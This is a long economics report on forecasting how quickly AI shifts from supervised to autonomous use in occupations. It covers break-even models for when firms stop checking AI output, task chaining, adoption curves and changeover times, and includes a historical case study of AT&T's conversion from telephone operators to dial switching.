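# Forecasting When AI Moves from Assistant to Autonomous Worker in an Occupation

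## What the switch is and what a sudden jump would mean

AI systems usually enter an occupation as assistants. The software drafts, suggests or calculates, and a person checks the result before it has any effect. In some kinds of work, people later stop checking, and the output goes straight to the customer. How quickly this switch happens once it starts in an occupation matters a great deal to workers and to anyone trying to plan for it.

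The switch is the change from mostly supervised to mostly autonomous use of AI in the core work of an occupation. Use is supervised when a person checks or approves the AI's output before it takes effect, and autonomous when the output takes effect without a person checking each case, though people may still read samples afterwards or take over unusual cases. In customer support, for example, the core work is answering customers. When a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never came, an AI system might look up the order and draft a reply offering a refund, which a support worker reads, edits if needed and sends. If the shop later lets the system send such replies itself, that use becomes autonomous.

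Does the switch in a given occupation happen suddenly or over many years? What could someone measure to predict it?

### Steps, tasks and the cost of checking

AI enters an occupation piece by piece. A step is the smallest unit of work, such as looking up a customer's order. A task is a group of steps that leads to one deliverable, such as a reply that settles the customer's complaint. An occupation is the set of tasks that employers hire people to do, so a customer support worker also takes phone calls and arranges returns. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. A shop that lets AI send its refund replies has switched roughly one task out of eighteen.

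Economists don't all use these words the same way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses "step" for what the classic models call a task. It also separates "augmented" steps, where a person verifies the AI's output, from "automated" ones, which the AI completes with no direct human intervention. This distinction resembles the one between supervised and autonomous use, but it applies to steps rather than whole tasks. If the support worker reads only the finished reply, the reply is augmented and the order look-up behind it is automated, because nobody has verified the look-up. The paper calls such a run of AI steps with one check at the end an AI chain. The task as a whole still counts as supervised, because a person approves the reply before the customer sees it.

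Whether the shop should keep paying for that approval depends mostly on reliability, the share of attempts at a given kind of task that succeed, and on checking cost, the human time and money spent verifying one output. In an invented example, reading a draft takes one minute of a worker who earns $24 an hour, which costs 40 cents, and a bad reply costs the shop $8 on average in wrong refunds and lost business. If the worker catches every mistake, checking saves money as long as more than 5% of drafts are bad, since 5% of $8 is 40 cents. The required reliability, the point at which checking breaks even, is therefore 95%. Above it, checking every output costs more than the errors it prevents.

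The required reliability depends on the cost of a mistake. If the AI is closing customers' accounts and a mistake costs $400, it rises to 99.9%. It also depends on how well people check the AI's work. If a bored worker catches only half of the bad drafts, each check is worth half as much, and the required reliability for refund replies drops to 90%. So tasks at the same support desk can have different required reliabilities and switch at different dates.

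### Degrees of review

There are many levels of automation between a person approving every reply and nobody checking any. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people and computers control remotely operated underwater vehicles, is the origin of a ten-level scale that people still cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human.

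Supervised use ends at level 5, but level 6 is hard to classify. For example, a support system might display each draft for thirty seconds and then send it unless someone objects. A person is nominally supervising, but if half the drafts go out unread on a busy afternoon, those replies are autonomous use, whatever the company calls them.

Four degrees of review cover most arrangements in office work. The table applies them to a shop that sends 1,000 replies a day, again with invented numbers.

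| Degree of review | What happens to the replies | Replies that people read | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-case approval | A worker releases each draft | 1,000, before sending | Supervised |
| Exception handling | The system sends routine replies and holds back those that meet a rule, such as a refund above $100 | 80, before sending | Autonomous for 920, supervised for 80 |
| Sample audit | Every reply goes out, and a worker reads a random sample the next day | 20, after sending | Autonomous |
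| No review | Every reply goes out, and the shop hears of mistakes through complaints | 0 | Autonomous |

Real shops mix these, and exception handling pairs naturally with a sample audit. A shop can also move down the table without announcing it, for example by raising its refund limit from $100 to $200 and later to $500.

Newer scales for AI agents (software that carries out several steps on a user's behalf) sort systems by the role left to the human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for internal use, adopts the same five. The "approver" label is misleading because the human approves actions only in specified risky situations. This is exception handling, so a support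 system at that level already handles most of its replies autonomously.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, because that implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He argues that elevators and cameras are highly automated, yet their users still feel in charge. He also reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels. The objection is sound, and it limits what "autonomous use" can mean. A support manager who writes the refund rules, caps the amounts and can halt the system at once has plenty of control over replies she never reads. Autonomous use therefore means only that no person checks each case, whether or not people still control the system.

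The share of the work that AI does is separate from how much of its work people review. The AI might send 60% of the shop's replies unchecked and leave the hard 40% to staff. Li and colleagues treat automation as this kind of continuum, and they argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. If they are right, some occupations will pass the halfway mark and then remain partly automated.

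### Four places where a jump could occur

Someone who predicts that AI will "suddenly" take over support work could mean a sudden change in what the AI can do, in whether one firm checks the AI's work, in that firm's staffing, or in the occupation across a whole country. People often confuse these, but a sudden change in one doesn't necessarily cause a sudden change in the next.

A new model might raise the share of good refund replies from 80% to 97% overnight, but that alone changes nothing at the shop. Feng and colleagues describe the same agent at each of their five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, the tools and the user's request fixed. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's ability. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people set up AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, likewise separates what AI could technically do from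 whether a product makes that ability available to workers. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, lists obstacles between ability and use, including cost, missing data, governance rules, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. At the shop, the obstacle could simply be an order database that the AI cannot read.

A firm can suddenly change how it uses AI even when the technology improves gradually. Suppose an AI's reliability on refund replies starts at 92% and rises by a point each quarter. The manager keeps the approval step until reliability passes 95%, then turns it off. In Demirer and colleagues' model of a cost-minimising firm, small improvements in AI may likewise change little until quality crosses a threshold, and then the cheapest arrangement changes abruptly. A large improvement can also leave the firm's decision unchanged. If reliability leapt from 70%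 to 90%, the shop would still keep its approval step because 90% is below the threshold.

Staffing may not change as quickly as the task. The twelve people who did the approvals stop doing them on Monday, but they also take calls and sort out returns. Our shop might dismiss eight of them within the month, or it might reach the same headcount over four years by not replacing people who leave. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which the firm changes only how it deploys AI, from a long run, in which it also redraws the boundaries of jobs. *Position* adds that AI tools may reduce the need for some support functions while raising demand for oversight and integration. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the organisation's choice between people and AI but deliberately leaves out how firms assemble jobs from tasks, which is a good reason not to infer one from the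 other.

Across a country, an occupation can change slowly even if thousands of employers each switch suddenly. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, describes the standard explanation. Each adopter switches when the benefit exceeds the cost, but benefits differ between adopters, so the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. She adds that even firms that would gain may delay, because they can't recover much of the cost of adopting and may be unsure of the benefit.

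The support example shows how much the speed of the overall change depends on the differences between firms. Suppose the AI's error rate halves every year, and that shops tolerate anything from 10% errors (cheap phone cases) down to 0.1% (prescription medicines), with as many shops between 10% and 1% as between 1% and 0.1%. Even if each shop switches in a single day, the share of shops that have switched would take a little over five years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths. If the error rate fell tenfold each year, the same rise would take about nineteen months. If the shops were all alike, tolerating between 2% and 1% errors, it would take less than a year even with the error rate only halving annually.

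A country can also jump without its existing firms deciding to stop checking the AI's work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives conditions under which rising AI capability replaces workers gradually, and others under which it replaces them suddenly. Sudden replacement happens across firms. In an economy that has already split into all-human and all-machine companies, a change in AI capability can wipe out the all-human ones. In support work, outsourced call centres would lose their clients to AI-only rivals.

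Some think so many steps separate a new AI ability from national change that the change must be slow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the case from the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which new methods lead to products, firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms then adjust, a sequence that takes decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that institutional friction, the work of integrating systems and cost may slow the spread of AI even if its abilities advance rapidly.

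### Changeover time

This report measures a switch by its changeover time, so that people can agree afterwards on whether it was sudden. Changeover time is the number of years autonomous use takes to grow from 10% to 90% of an occupation's core output. The measure comes from research on energy and transport. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, call it "turnover time" and apply it to market shares. Here, one or two years counts as sudden and a decade or more counts as gradual. Times in between may well be common. Grubler and colleagues give 12 years for cars replacing horses in the United States, and the same for the replacement of steam locomotives there.

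A logistic function often fits S-curves of this kind. The share at time *t* is 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date when the share reaches half and k sets the steepness. The changeover time is then ln 81 / k, or about 4.4 / k. The move from 10% to 20% takes about 18% of the changeover time, so it can provide a rough early estimate of the total. If autonomous replies in support went from 10% to 20% of the national total in four months, the curve would imply a changeover of just under two years. If the same move took two years, the changeover would take about eleven. Real data don't follow the curve exactly, so an estimate from two early points is unreliable.

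The choice of what to count matters more than the formula. Grubler and colleagues insist on separating stocks from flows, as with the catalytic converter. Once regulation required it, every new car sold in the United States had one within a year, but it took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on the road. Likewise, in customer support the right figure is the share of all cases that AI settles with no person checking, not the share of new software contracts that allow AI to send replies unsupervised. Even the right figure overstates how much work AI has taken over if it handles the easy cases, since 90% of the cases might have taken only 60% of the hours.

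An occupation may level off before 90%, as it would if partial automation is the cheapest long-run arrangement. It then has no changeover time, and a report should give the level where it stopped. Changeover time also leaves out the wait before 10%. In a set of 16 energy technologies that Grubler and colleagues cite, the trial period before 2.5% of potential users had adopted averaged 22 years. A fast changeover can follow a very long wait, so the speed of a switch and its date need separate forecasts.

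Any warning would also have to come during the wait. A leading indicator is a measurable sign that changes before the switch happens. At the shop, it might be the share of drafts that the support worker sends unedited. That share could climb from half to nearly all while every reply still officially needed human approval.

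## Economic models of when a firm stops checking

The share of drafts that a support worker sends unedited gives the shop a rough estimate of its AI's reliability. This share is useful as a warning only if somebody knows how high it must climb before turning off the approval step makes sense. Economists have several models of that decision. Most predict that a firm can change abruptly while the AI improves smoothly, but the models differ on how much of the work the firm then hands over.

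### The break-even rule

Call the AI's reliability p, the cost of an uncaught error L, the share of errors a reviewer catches d, and the cost of checking one output r. If nobody checks, errors cost the firm (1 − p) × L per output on average. If somebody checks everything, the firm pays r each time and still bears the errors the reviewer misses, which come to (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The reviewer therefore prevents (1 − p) × d × L of damage per output, and checking stops paying when

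(1 − p) × d × L < r

The required reliability is then 1 − r / (d × L).

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to prepare documents for clients, and a review costs $8 and catches 80% of errors. If an error in an expense report costs $500, the AI must be 98% reliable before the firm can save money by skipping review. If an error in a tax filing costs $50,000, it must be 99.98% reliable, which means an error rate one hundredth of that allowed for expense reports.

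The firm also has to estimate p. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than 2% of the time, a reviewer needs to see about 150 outputs in a row without an error. For a failure rate below 0.02%, the reviewer needs about 15,000. At $8 a review, that costs $1,200 for the expense reports and $120,000 for the tax filings, and a small firm might need years to prepare that many filings. So where errors are expensive, sensible firms will keep checking well after the AI has passed the break-even point, because they can't yet tell that it has.

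Human attention pushes the other way, since a bored reviewer lowers the required reliability. Li and colleagues describe research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that people make less effort when an AI shows them a confident prediction. A better AI can therefore make its reviewers worse, which brings the end of checking closer from both sides. (A firm that notices could also fix the review, for example by planting errors to keep people alert.)

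The rule so far treats all outputs alike, but they seldom are. Suppose the AI gets 97% of expense reports right overall, which is below the 98% needed for the firm to stop checking. If it gets 99.5% of the routine nine-tenths right and only 74.5% of the rest, and the firm can tell the two groups apart, the firm should already stop checking the routine ones. Agarwal et al. reach the same policy for classification work, in which the AI handles the cases where it is confident and people handle the uncertain ones. A firm that sorts its cases well can therefore move to autonomous use over several years, one group of cases at a time.

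### One check for a whole chain

Most tasks have many steps, and a person could check each one. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, firms prefer to have AI complete a chain of steps because a worker then has to check only the last one. However, the chain succeeds only if every step does, and the worker tries again after each failure. The expected time the worker spends on the chain is therefore the time needed for the final check divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

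The paper's three-step example uses abstract units of time. It is easier to follow if we read the units as minutes and name the steps.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search old records | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Settle a disputed point | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Draft the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the drafting is worth giving to the AI. Checking a records search takes as long as doing one, and the AI usually gets the disputed point wrong. If the worker does those two steps and the AI drafts the letter, the job takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and the worker checks only the finished letter, it takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. This is less than half the time, even though the worker checks nearly four letters on average to get a correct one.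 Nearly all of the time saved comes from the records search, which the worker no longer does or checks. The AI handles the disputed point even though a person is better at it, because doing it by hand would break the chain of AI steps.

This depends on the worker being able to tell from the letter alone that the records search went wrong. The model assumes that the final check finds every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues argue that a small increase in checking time per step would not change the logic. That is true, but a larger increase could. In this example, the gain over the original arrangement disappears if checking the finished letter takes nine minutes instead of four. Nine minutes is plausible if the checker has to look up every citation, as lawyers sometimes do with a brief.

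The same formula can also produce abrupt reorganisation. In a version of the example without the records search, the two remaining steps are drafting the letter and settling the disputed point. The general quality of AI rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the AI's success rate equals that quality on drafting and its eleventh power on the disputed point. Below a quality of 0.50, the worker does everything by hand in 14 minutes. From 0.50 to about 0.92, the AI drafts and the worker settles the disputed point, and the time per letter falls from 14 minutes to 10.3. Above 0.92, chaining both steps is fastest, so the worker abruptly stops settling the disputed point. Raising quality from 0.50 to 0.92 saves less than four minutes per letter, while raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves more than six.

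At the threshold, though, the two arrangements cost the same, so the firm has no urgent reason to switch. At a quality of 0.95 the chain takes 7.4 minutes instead of 10.2, and that saving might be enough to cover retraining people. Firms with any cost of reorganising will switch some time after the threshold, so an outsider who knew the threshold exactly would still predict too early a date.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The cheapest plan uses no AI if the good and bad steps alternate, but uses AI for both good steps if they are next to each other. Counting the steps AI can do would not distinguish the two workflows.

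In this model, a worker still checks the end of every chain, so the number of checks falls steeply but the firm never reaches autonomous use. To reach it, the firm has to apply the break-even rule to the whole chain. If the finished output needs 98% reliability and the chain has twenty steps that fail independently, each step needs to be about 99.9% reliable. Experiments on long tasks can test whether step errors combine this way.

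### What the task data show

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in real work. They took the tasks of 872 occupations from O\*NET, asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in the order people would do them, and marked a task as done by AI if it appeared that way in Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude. As a check on the ordering, they used a second collection of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with the steps in the order practitioners wrote down.

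Steps done by AI cluster together. Their runs average 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than chance produced in 1,000 random reshufflings, though even 1.45 steps is barely a chain. A task is also more likely to go to AI if the task directly before or after it does. The difference is about 11 percentage points in a plain comparison and 4 to 6 points among similar occupations or similar kinds of work. The smaller estimate is more credible, but it could still partly reflect neighbouring tasks that suit AI for the same reasons.

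In the business processes, workflows whose AI-suitable steps are further apart use less AI than others with the same share of suitable steps. In the O\*NET occupations, the estimated relationship is close to zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the better record of step order in the business processes. This is plausible, but the business process data are also limited, because only 4% of the steps count as done by AI, after an imperfect matching to O\*NET.

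These tests all measure correlations at a single point in time. They support the idea that firms hand over neighbouring steps together, but none followed a firm as AI improved. The prediction that matters most for a sudden switch, that firms reorganise abruptly at a threshold, therefore remains theoretical.

### Jobs whose tasks multiply

The tasks in one person's job are linked differently from the steps in a workflow chain. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that the quality of each task multiplies into the value of the whole, so one bad task spoils the rest. The name comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automation decisions are discrete and that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly.

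In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the newsletter writer aleximas models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours evenly among tasks. The more hours a task gets, the higher its quality. The firm can rent a machine to do a task at a fixed quality. If it does, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each one better.

An invented example shows how this can lead a firm to automate two tasks at once. A worker has four tasks, each at quality 1, so output is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine that does one task costs 1.4 to rent. If its quality is 0.95, automating one task gives the worker a third more time for each of the others, and output rises to 0.95 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or 2.25. After rent, that leaves 0.85, less than the 1 the firm gets with no machines. Two machines leave 0.81. If machine quality rises to 0.98, one machine leaves 0.92 but two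 leave 1.04, so the firm goes from no machines to two. The second machine is worth more than the first because it adds to the time the first has already freed. If machines were cheaper, with a rent of 1.0, the firm would have automated one task first.

While this goes on, the remaining worker becomes more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also find that when tasks depend on one another this way, the usual exposure scores, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate how many people lose work. But aleximas points out that the firm's incentive changes when only one task is left. If automating a task costs $10 million and nineteen others still need a person, the firm gains some quality and keeps paying the wage. If that task is the last one, the same $10 million removes the wage. So firms should put the most effort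 into automating jobs with few tasks, and truck driving is more at risk than management consulting even though consulting scores higher on exposure.

A commenter on aleximas's post concluded that such workers become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". This is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured it. If it is right, wages and hiring would look healthy right up to the switch, so they would be poor leading indicators in the occupations where the switch is most sudden.

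Lumps of this kind need the list of tasks in a job to stay fixed, but firms can change that list over time. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which they do. In that model, smooth technical change mostly shifts the content of jobs smoothly. Discrete reorganisation happens when the number of jobs changes or when machines have standardised interfaces, which let a firm split a job without anyone having to reconstruct what the previous person did. In the long-run version of the model by Demirer and colleagues, AI reduces the skill a broad job demands, which favours merging jobs, but it also makes handing work from one person to another cheaper, which favours splitting them. They don't predict which effect will be larger.

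### All to the cheaper side, or a lasting split

The simplest model, in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, describes an organisation that divides a task between people and AI to minimise total cost. The cost of each includes a charge for risk, which for AI covers unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. Because total cost is a weighted average of the two, the organisation gives the whole task to whichever costs less, unless the costs are exactly equal. If a person costs $8.00 per case, people do everything when the AI costs $8.01, and the AI does everything when it costs $7.99.

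In the model, AI can become cheaper than a person without improving, because the organisation spreads the development cost over more uses. If development cost $1 million and each use costs $3 in computing and risk, the AI costs $13 per case at 100,000 cases and $4 at a million. If a person costs $8 per case, the AI becomes cheaper above 200,000 cases. The paper also shows that once AI alone is the cheapest choice, it stays the cheapest as long as its cost doesn't rise, the human cost doesn't change and switching is nearly free.

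In this model, an organisation can keep using a mixture of people and AI if a rule requires a minimum human share, or if it has several tasks with different costs. The second condition holds in nearly every occupation. An accounting firm with eighteen kinds of document would make eighteen separate jumps, which could happen close together or be spread over many years.

Li and colleagues replace the straight-line cost that produces the jump with one in which each further point of accuracy costs more than the last. The labour saved is roughly proportional to the uncertainty the AI removes. For example, sorting an item into one of eight categories is equivalent to answering three yes-or-no questions. An AI that narrows the choice to two categories has answered two of them, so it saves two-thirds of the work. The firm buys accuracy until the next point would cost more than the labour it saves.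 That often happens before the AI can do the job alone, and a person then does the remaining work permanently.

They estimated the cost curve for image recognition by training a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, each at several training lengths. On a task with 500 categories, a small set-up saved 35% of the labour. A set-up with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger saved 75%. On a two-category task, the same increase raised the saving only from 80% to 91%.

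They then applied the curve to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people to learn how often workers make mistakes on them. If each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for 10.8% of the pay for these tasks. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points and full automation 2.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the cost.

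The result changes when firms share systems. If one supplier serves the whole economy with a system for each task, 99.6% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, and full automation is the best choice for 95.8%. If firms share only within a narrow industry group, 96.7% is worth automating. Where those groups choose partial automation, the AI does 93% of the visual work on average. These results seem to conflict with the claim by Li and colleagues that partial automation is often the lasting optimum. The claim holds if firms build their own systems, and for difficult tasks such as telling hundreds of animal species apart. It looks weak for standard tasks that a supplier can sell to everyone, and Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models by use.

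One difference between the camps is that the firm pays to make AI more reliable in the vision model, while in the chain model the improvement comes from outside the firm. A firm that rents a general-purpose model gets most improvements by waiting for the next version, but one that inspects its own unusual machine parts has to collect the training photographs itself.

They also disagree about how much work is left to the person. Li and colleagues assume it shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, and support this with experiments on reaction and reading times. Demirer and colleagues treat a check as a fixed cost, the same whether it covers one step or five. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to open the scan and study it, so a fixed cost seems closer to the truth for skilled work. If so, a mostly reliable AI saves less than its accuracy suggests, and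 the big saving comes only when the firm stops checking.

Neither model includes L, the loss from an error. Li and colleagues define full automation as matching the accuracy of present workers, but under the break-even rule that isn't enough for a firm to stop checking. If people get 3% of tax filings wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, the firm should still pay someone $8 to check the AI's work when $50,000 is at stake, even if replacing the people looks sensible.

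### AI workers that need no integration

All these models leave room for the further cost of fitting AI into a firm's software and routines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that this cost will disappear. Firms have to rebuild their workflows around chatbots, which takes time. A capable enough agent would be a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, reads the documents, uses the same software and messages its colleagues. He expected many firms to still be working out how to use the weaker tools when such agents appeared, so the economic effect could arrive somewhat discontinuously.

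Suppose the accounting firm's AI has reached 99% accuracy on expense reports. Dropping the $8 check now adds $4 in errors per report, for a net saving of $4. A firm with 10,000 reports a year saves $40,000, so if integration costs $100,000, it recovers the money in two and a half years. A firm with 1,000 reports needs 25 years and won't make the change. If setting up a drop-in worker costs $2,000, the larger firm recovers it in under three weeks and the smaller one in six months. Integration costs therefore delay firms for which the AI is already reliable enough, and removing those costs would lead these firms to stop checking at about the same time.

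But the queue contains only those firms. A drop-in worker that is right 99% of the time would let firms whose errors cost less than $1,000 stop checking, but the tax filings would still be checked. Employers also check the work of new human hires, often for months, so a drop-in AI would presumably start under supervision too.

The economist Ben Jones raises a broader objection in *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, a Kellogg Insight podcast episode. He argues that automation never takes over everything, because it keeps creating bottlenecks that only people can solve. He was responding to the general idea that AI will do every job, not to Aschenbrenner in particular. Economic history supports him; even AT&T, which owned the network and had the machines, took nearly a century to finish replacing its telephone operators. But earlier machines could each do only one thing, whereas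 Aschenbrenner's argument assumes an agent that can also handle the new bottlenecks. The two differ on whether AI can do the work that its own adoption creates, and past machines offer little evidence about that.

### From many thresholds to one slope

As with the support shops, an occupation can change gradually even if every firm in it switches abruptly. Demirer and colleagues derive this formally from a model in which no firm gradually swaps one kind of labour for another. Firms differ in how well they can use the same AI, so more of them use AI labour as it gets cheaper. Under some strong assumptions, such as every firm organising its work identically, their combined output follows the kind of smooth production function that economists use for whole economies. They add that nobody can infer the underlying workflows from this combined function, so national statistics can't show how close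 individual firms are to their thresholds.

The break-even rule determines how long the changeover takes. A firm tolerates a failure rate of up to r / (d × L). With the same $8 review, errors that cost between $500 and $50,000 give tolerable failure rates between 2% and 0.02%, the same 100-fold range as for the support shops. If the AI's failure rate again halves every year, it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, years to fall from the most tolerant firm's limit to the strictest firm's. If firms are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the changeover time is four-fifths of that, or 5.3 years.

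The general formula is 0.8 × log₂(spread) × halving time. The table gives the changeover time in years.

| Spread of tolerable failure rates | Failure rate halves every 4 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Factor of 100 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 15.9 |

The length of the changeover depends more on the halving time than on the spread. Doubling the halving time doubles the length of the changeover, while multiplying the spread by ten only adds a fixed number of years. If failure rates halve every four months, even an occupation with a spread of 100 changes over in a little over two years, which is still sudden.

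Checking an important document usually costs more than checking a trivial one, which would shorten these times. If reviewing a tax filing costs $80 instead of $8, the tolerable failure rate rises to 0.2% and the spread shrinks from 100 to 10. Firms may also cluster in the middle of the range. If the factor of 100 covers the middle 95% of a bell-shaped distribution, the changeover takes 4.3 years when failure rates halve every year. Integration costs and the time it takes to prove high reliability lengthen the changeover, especially for the strictest firms.

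The shift can also happen in jumps. Firms that use the same few models get improvements on the same day. In an occupation where firms' thresholds span a factor of 100, a release that cut failure rates tenfold would carry half the occupation past them at once. If one employer does 30% of the work, its decision alone moves the total by 30 percentage points. In such an occupation, that employer's costs of error and review may be more useful to a forecaster than the occupation's average.

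Those costs are also useful for forecasting because a researcher can collect them before anyone has switched. Insurance claims, refund records and reviewers' wages would give a rough estimate of the spread. The halving time has to come from testing the AI on the same kind of work.

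## How earlier occupations were automated

Earlier automation shows that occupations change slowly even though firms switch to machines abruptly, but it can't show how fast AI's error rate will fall. The best-documented case is the telephone operator. AT&T, which ran most American telephones for most of the twentieth century, replaced its operators one exchange at a time. Each exchange changed over in minutes, but converting the whole network took nearly sixty years.

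### From switchboard to dial

Until the 1910s, operators connected nearly all American telephone calls by hand. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) describes their work. A light on the switchboard showed that a caller was waiting. An "A" operator asked for the number and usually passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped people who had the wrong number.

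Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical replacement for telephone operators in 1889. In later versions, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved selectors at the exchange to connect the call to the right telephone. Nobody checked the connection, so dialled calls were autonomous use from the start.

AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved nothing. By 1917 the machines could match telephone operators on speed and errors, and AT&T's engineers began recommending them for large cities, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. The company opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on an island off California with about 2,000 residents, closed in June 1978.

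A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures puts the 10% mark in 1917 and the 90% mark in about 1955, a changeover time of 38 years. But AT&T had not yet opened any dial exchange in 1917, so the changeover probably took closer to 30 years. The Depression and wartime limits on copper both slowed the conversion to dial.

### Why an exchange changed all at once

At the cutover to dial service, workers moved the lines from the switchboard to the new equipment in a few minutes. Preparing for it took two or three years. The local company had to get regulators' approval, install the machinery (sometimes in a new building), give every subscriber a dial telephone, print new directories and teach people to dial. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until engineers put letters next to the numbers.

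Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that enters into nearly everything else the firm does. In their model, automating a task cuts costs, but the firm also saves money when connected tasks use the same technology. Suppose an activity costs 85 cents when done entirely by hand. If the firm automates only the switching, it saves 10 cents but loses 15 because the machine fits badly with the manual work around it, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates the surrounding work too, the cost drops to 65 cents. Because partial automation is worse than none here, the model gives a stronger reason to expect a jump in automation than the O-ring and chaining models do.

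The firm must still pay for all the conversions at once, so it may wait a long time for the machines to get cheaper or the market to grow. Feigenbaum and Gross point to hybrid seed corn as a technology that avoided this problem. Farmers adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions because they could plant it without changing much else.

### Why the country took decades

Large cities automated telephone switching first because manual switching got harder as a network grew. A network with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, while one with 2,000 has about two million. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the saving from mechanical switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers, so a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city gets a hundredth of the saving. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service. The share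 was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

Unlike AT&T, the few independent companies that bought Strowger's system early used it mainly in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Their machines only had to be better than no service at night, which was easier than beating a good operator.

City size predicts the order in which cities switched to dial telephones much better than it predicts the dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Regional managers decided when to convert each exchange. AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain the slow pace, because Britain's state-run service took from 1912 to 1976 to convert and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991.

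### What happened to the operators

To measure the effect on workers, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records to find when each city switched to dial. They then used census records to compare 261 towns that switched before 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not, before and after each switch. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

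Employment showed little sign of the coming automation. The number of young operators had been growing in these towns because AT&T automated where demand was outrunning its switchboards. The commenter on aleximas's post predicted this pattern, in which workers look more and more valuable until the switch, although here the growth in jobs came from a growing network.

National figures gave even less warning. Census Bureau tables show 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940 and about 420,000 in 1970. The number of calls kept growing, and people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and office switchboards. In 1970 machines were connecting nearly all local calls, but anyone judging automation by the number of operators would have concluded that it had failed.

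Feigenbaum and Gross also followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using a public genealogy site to trace women who had changed their names at marriage. Ten years later, operators whose town had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Younger women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have work as before, but more of them worked as secretaries and waitresses.

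### Elevator operators

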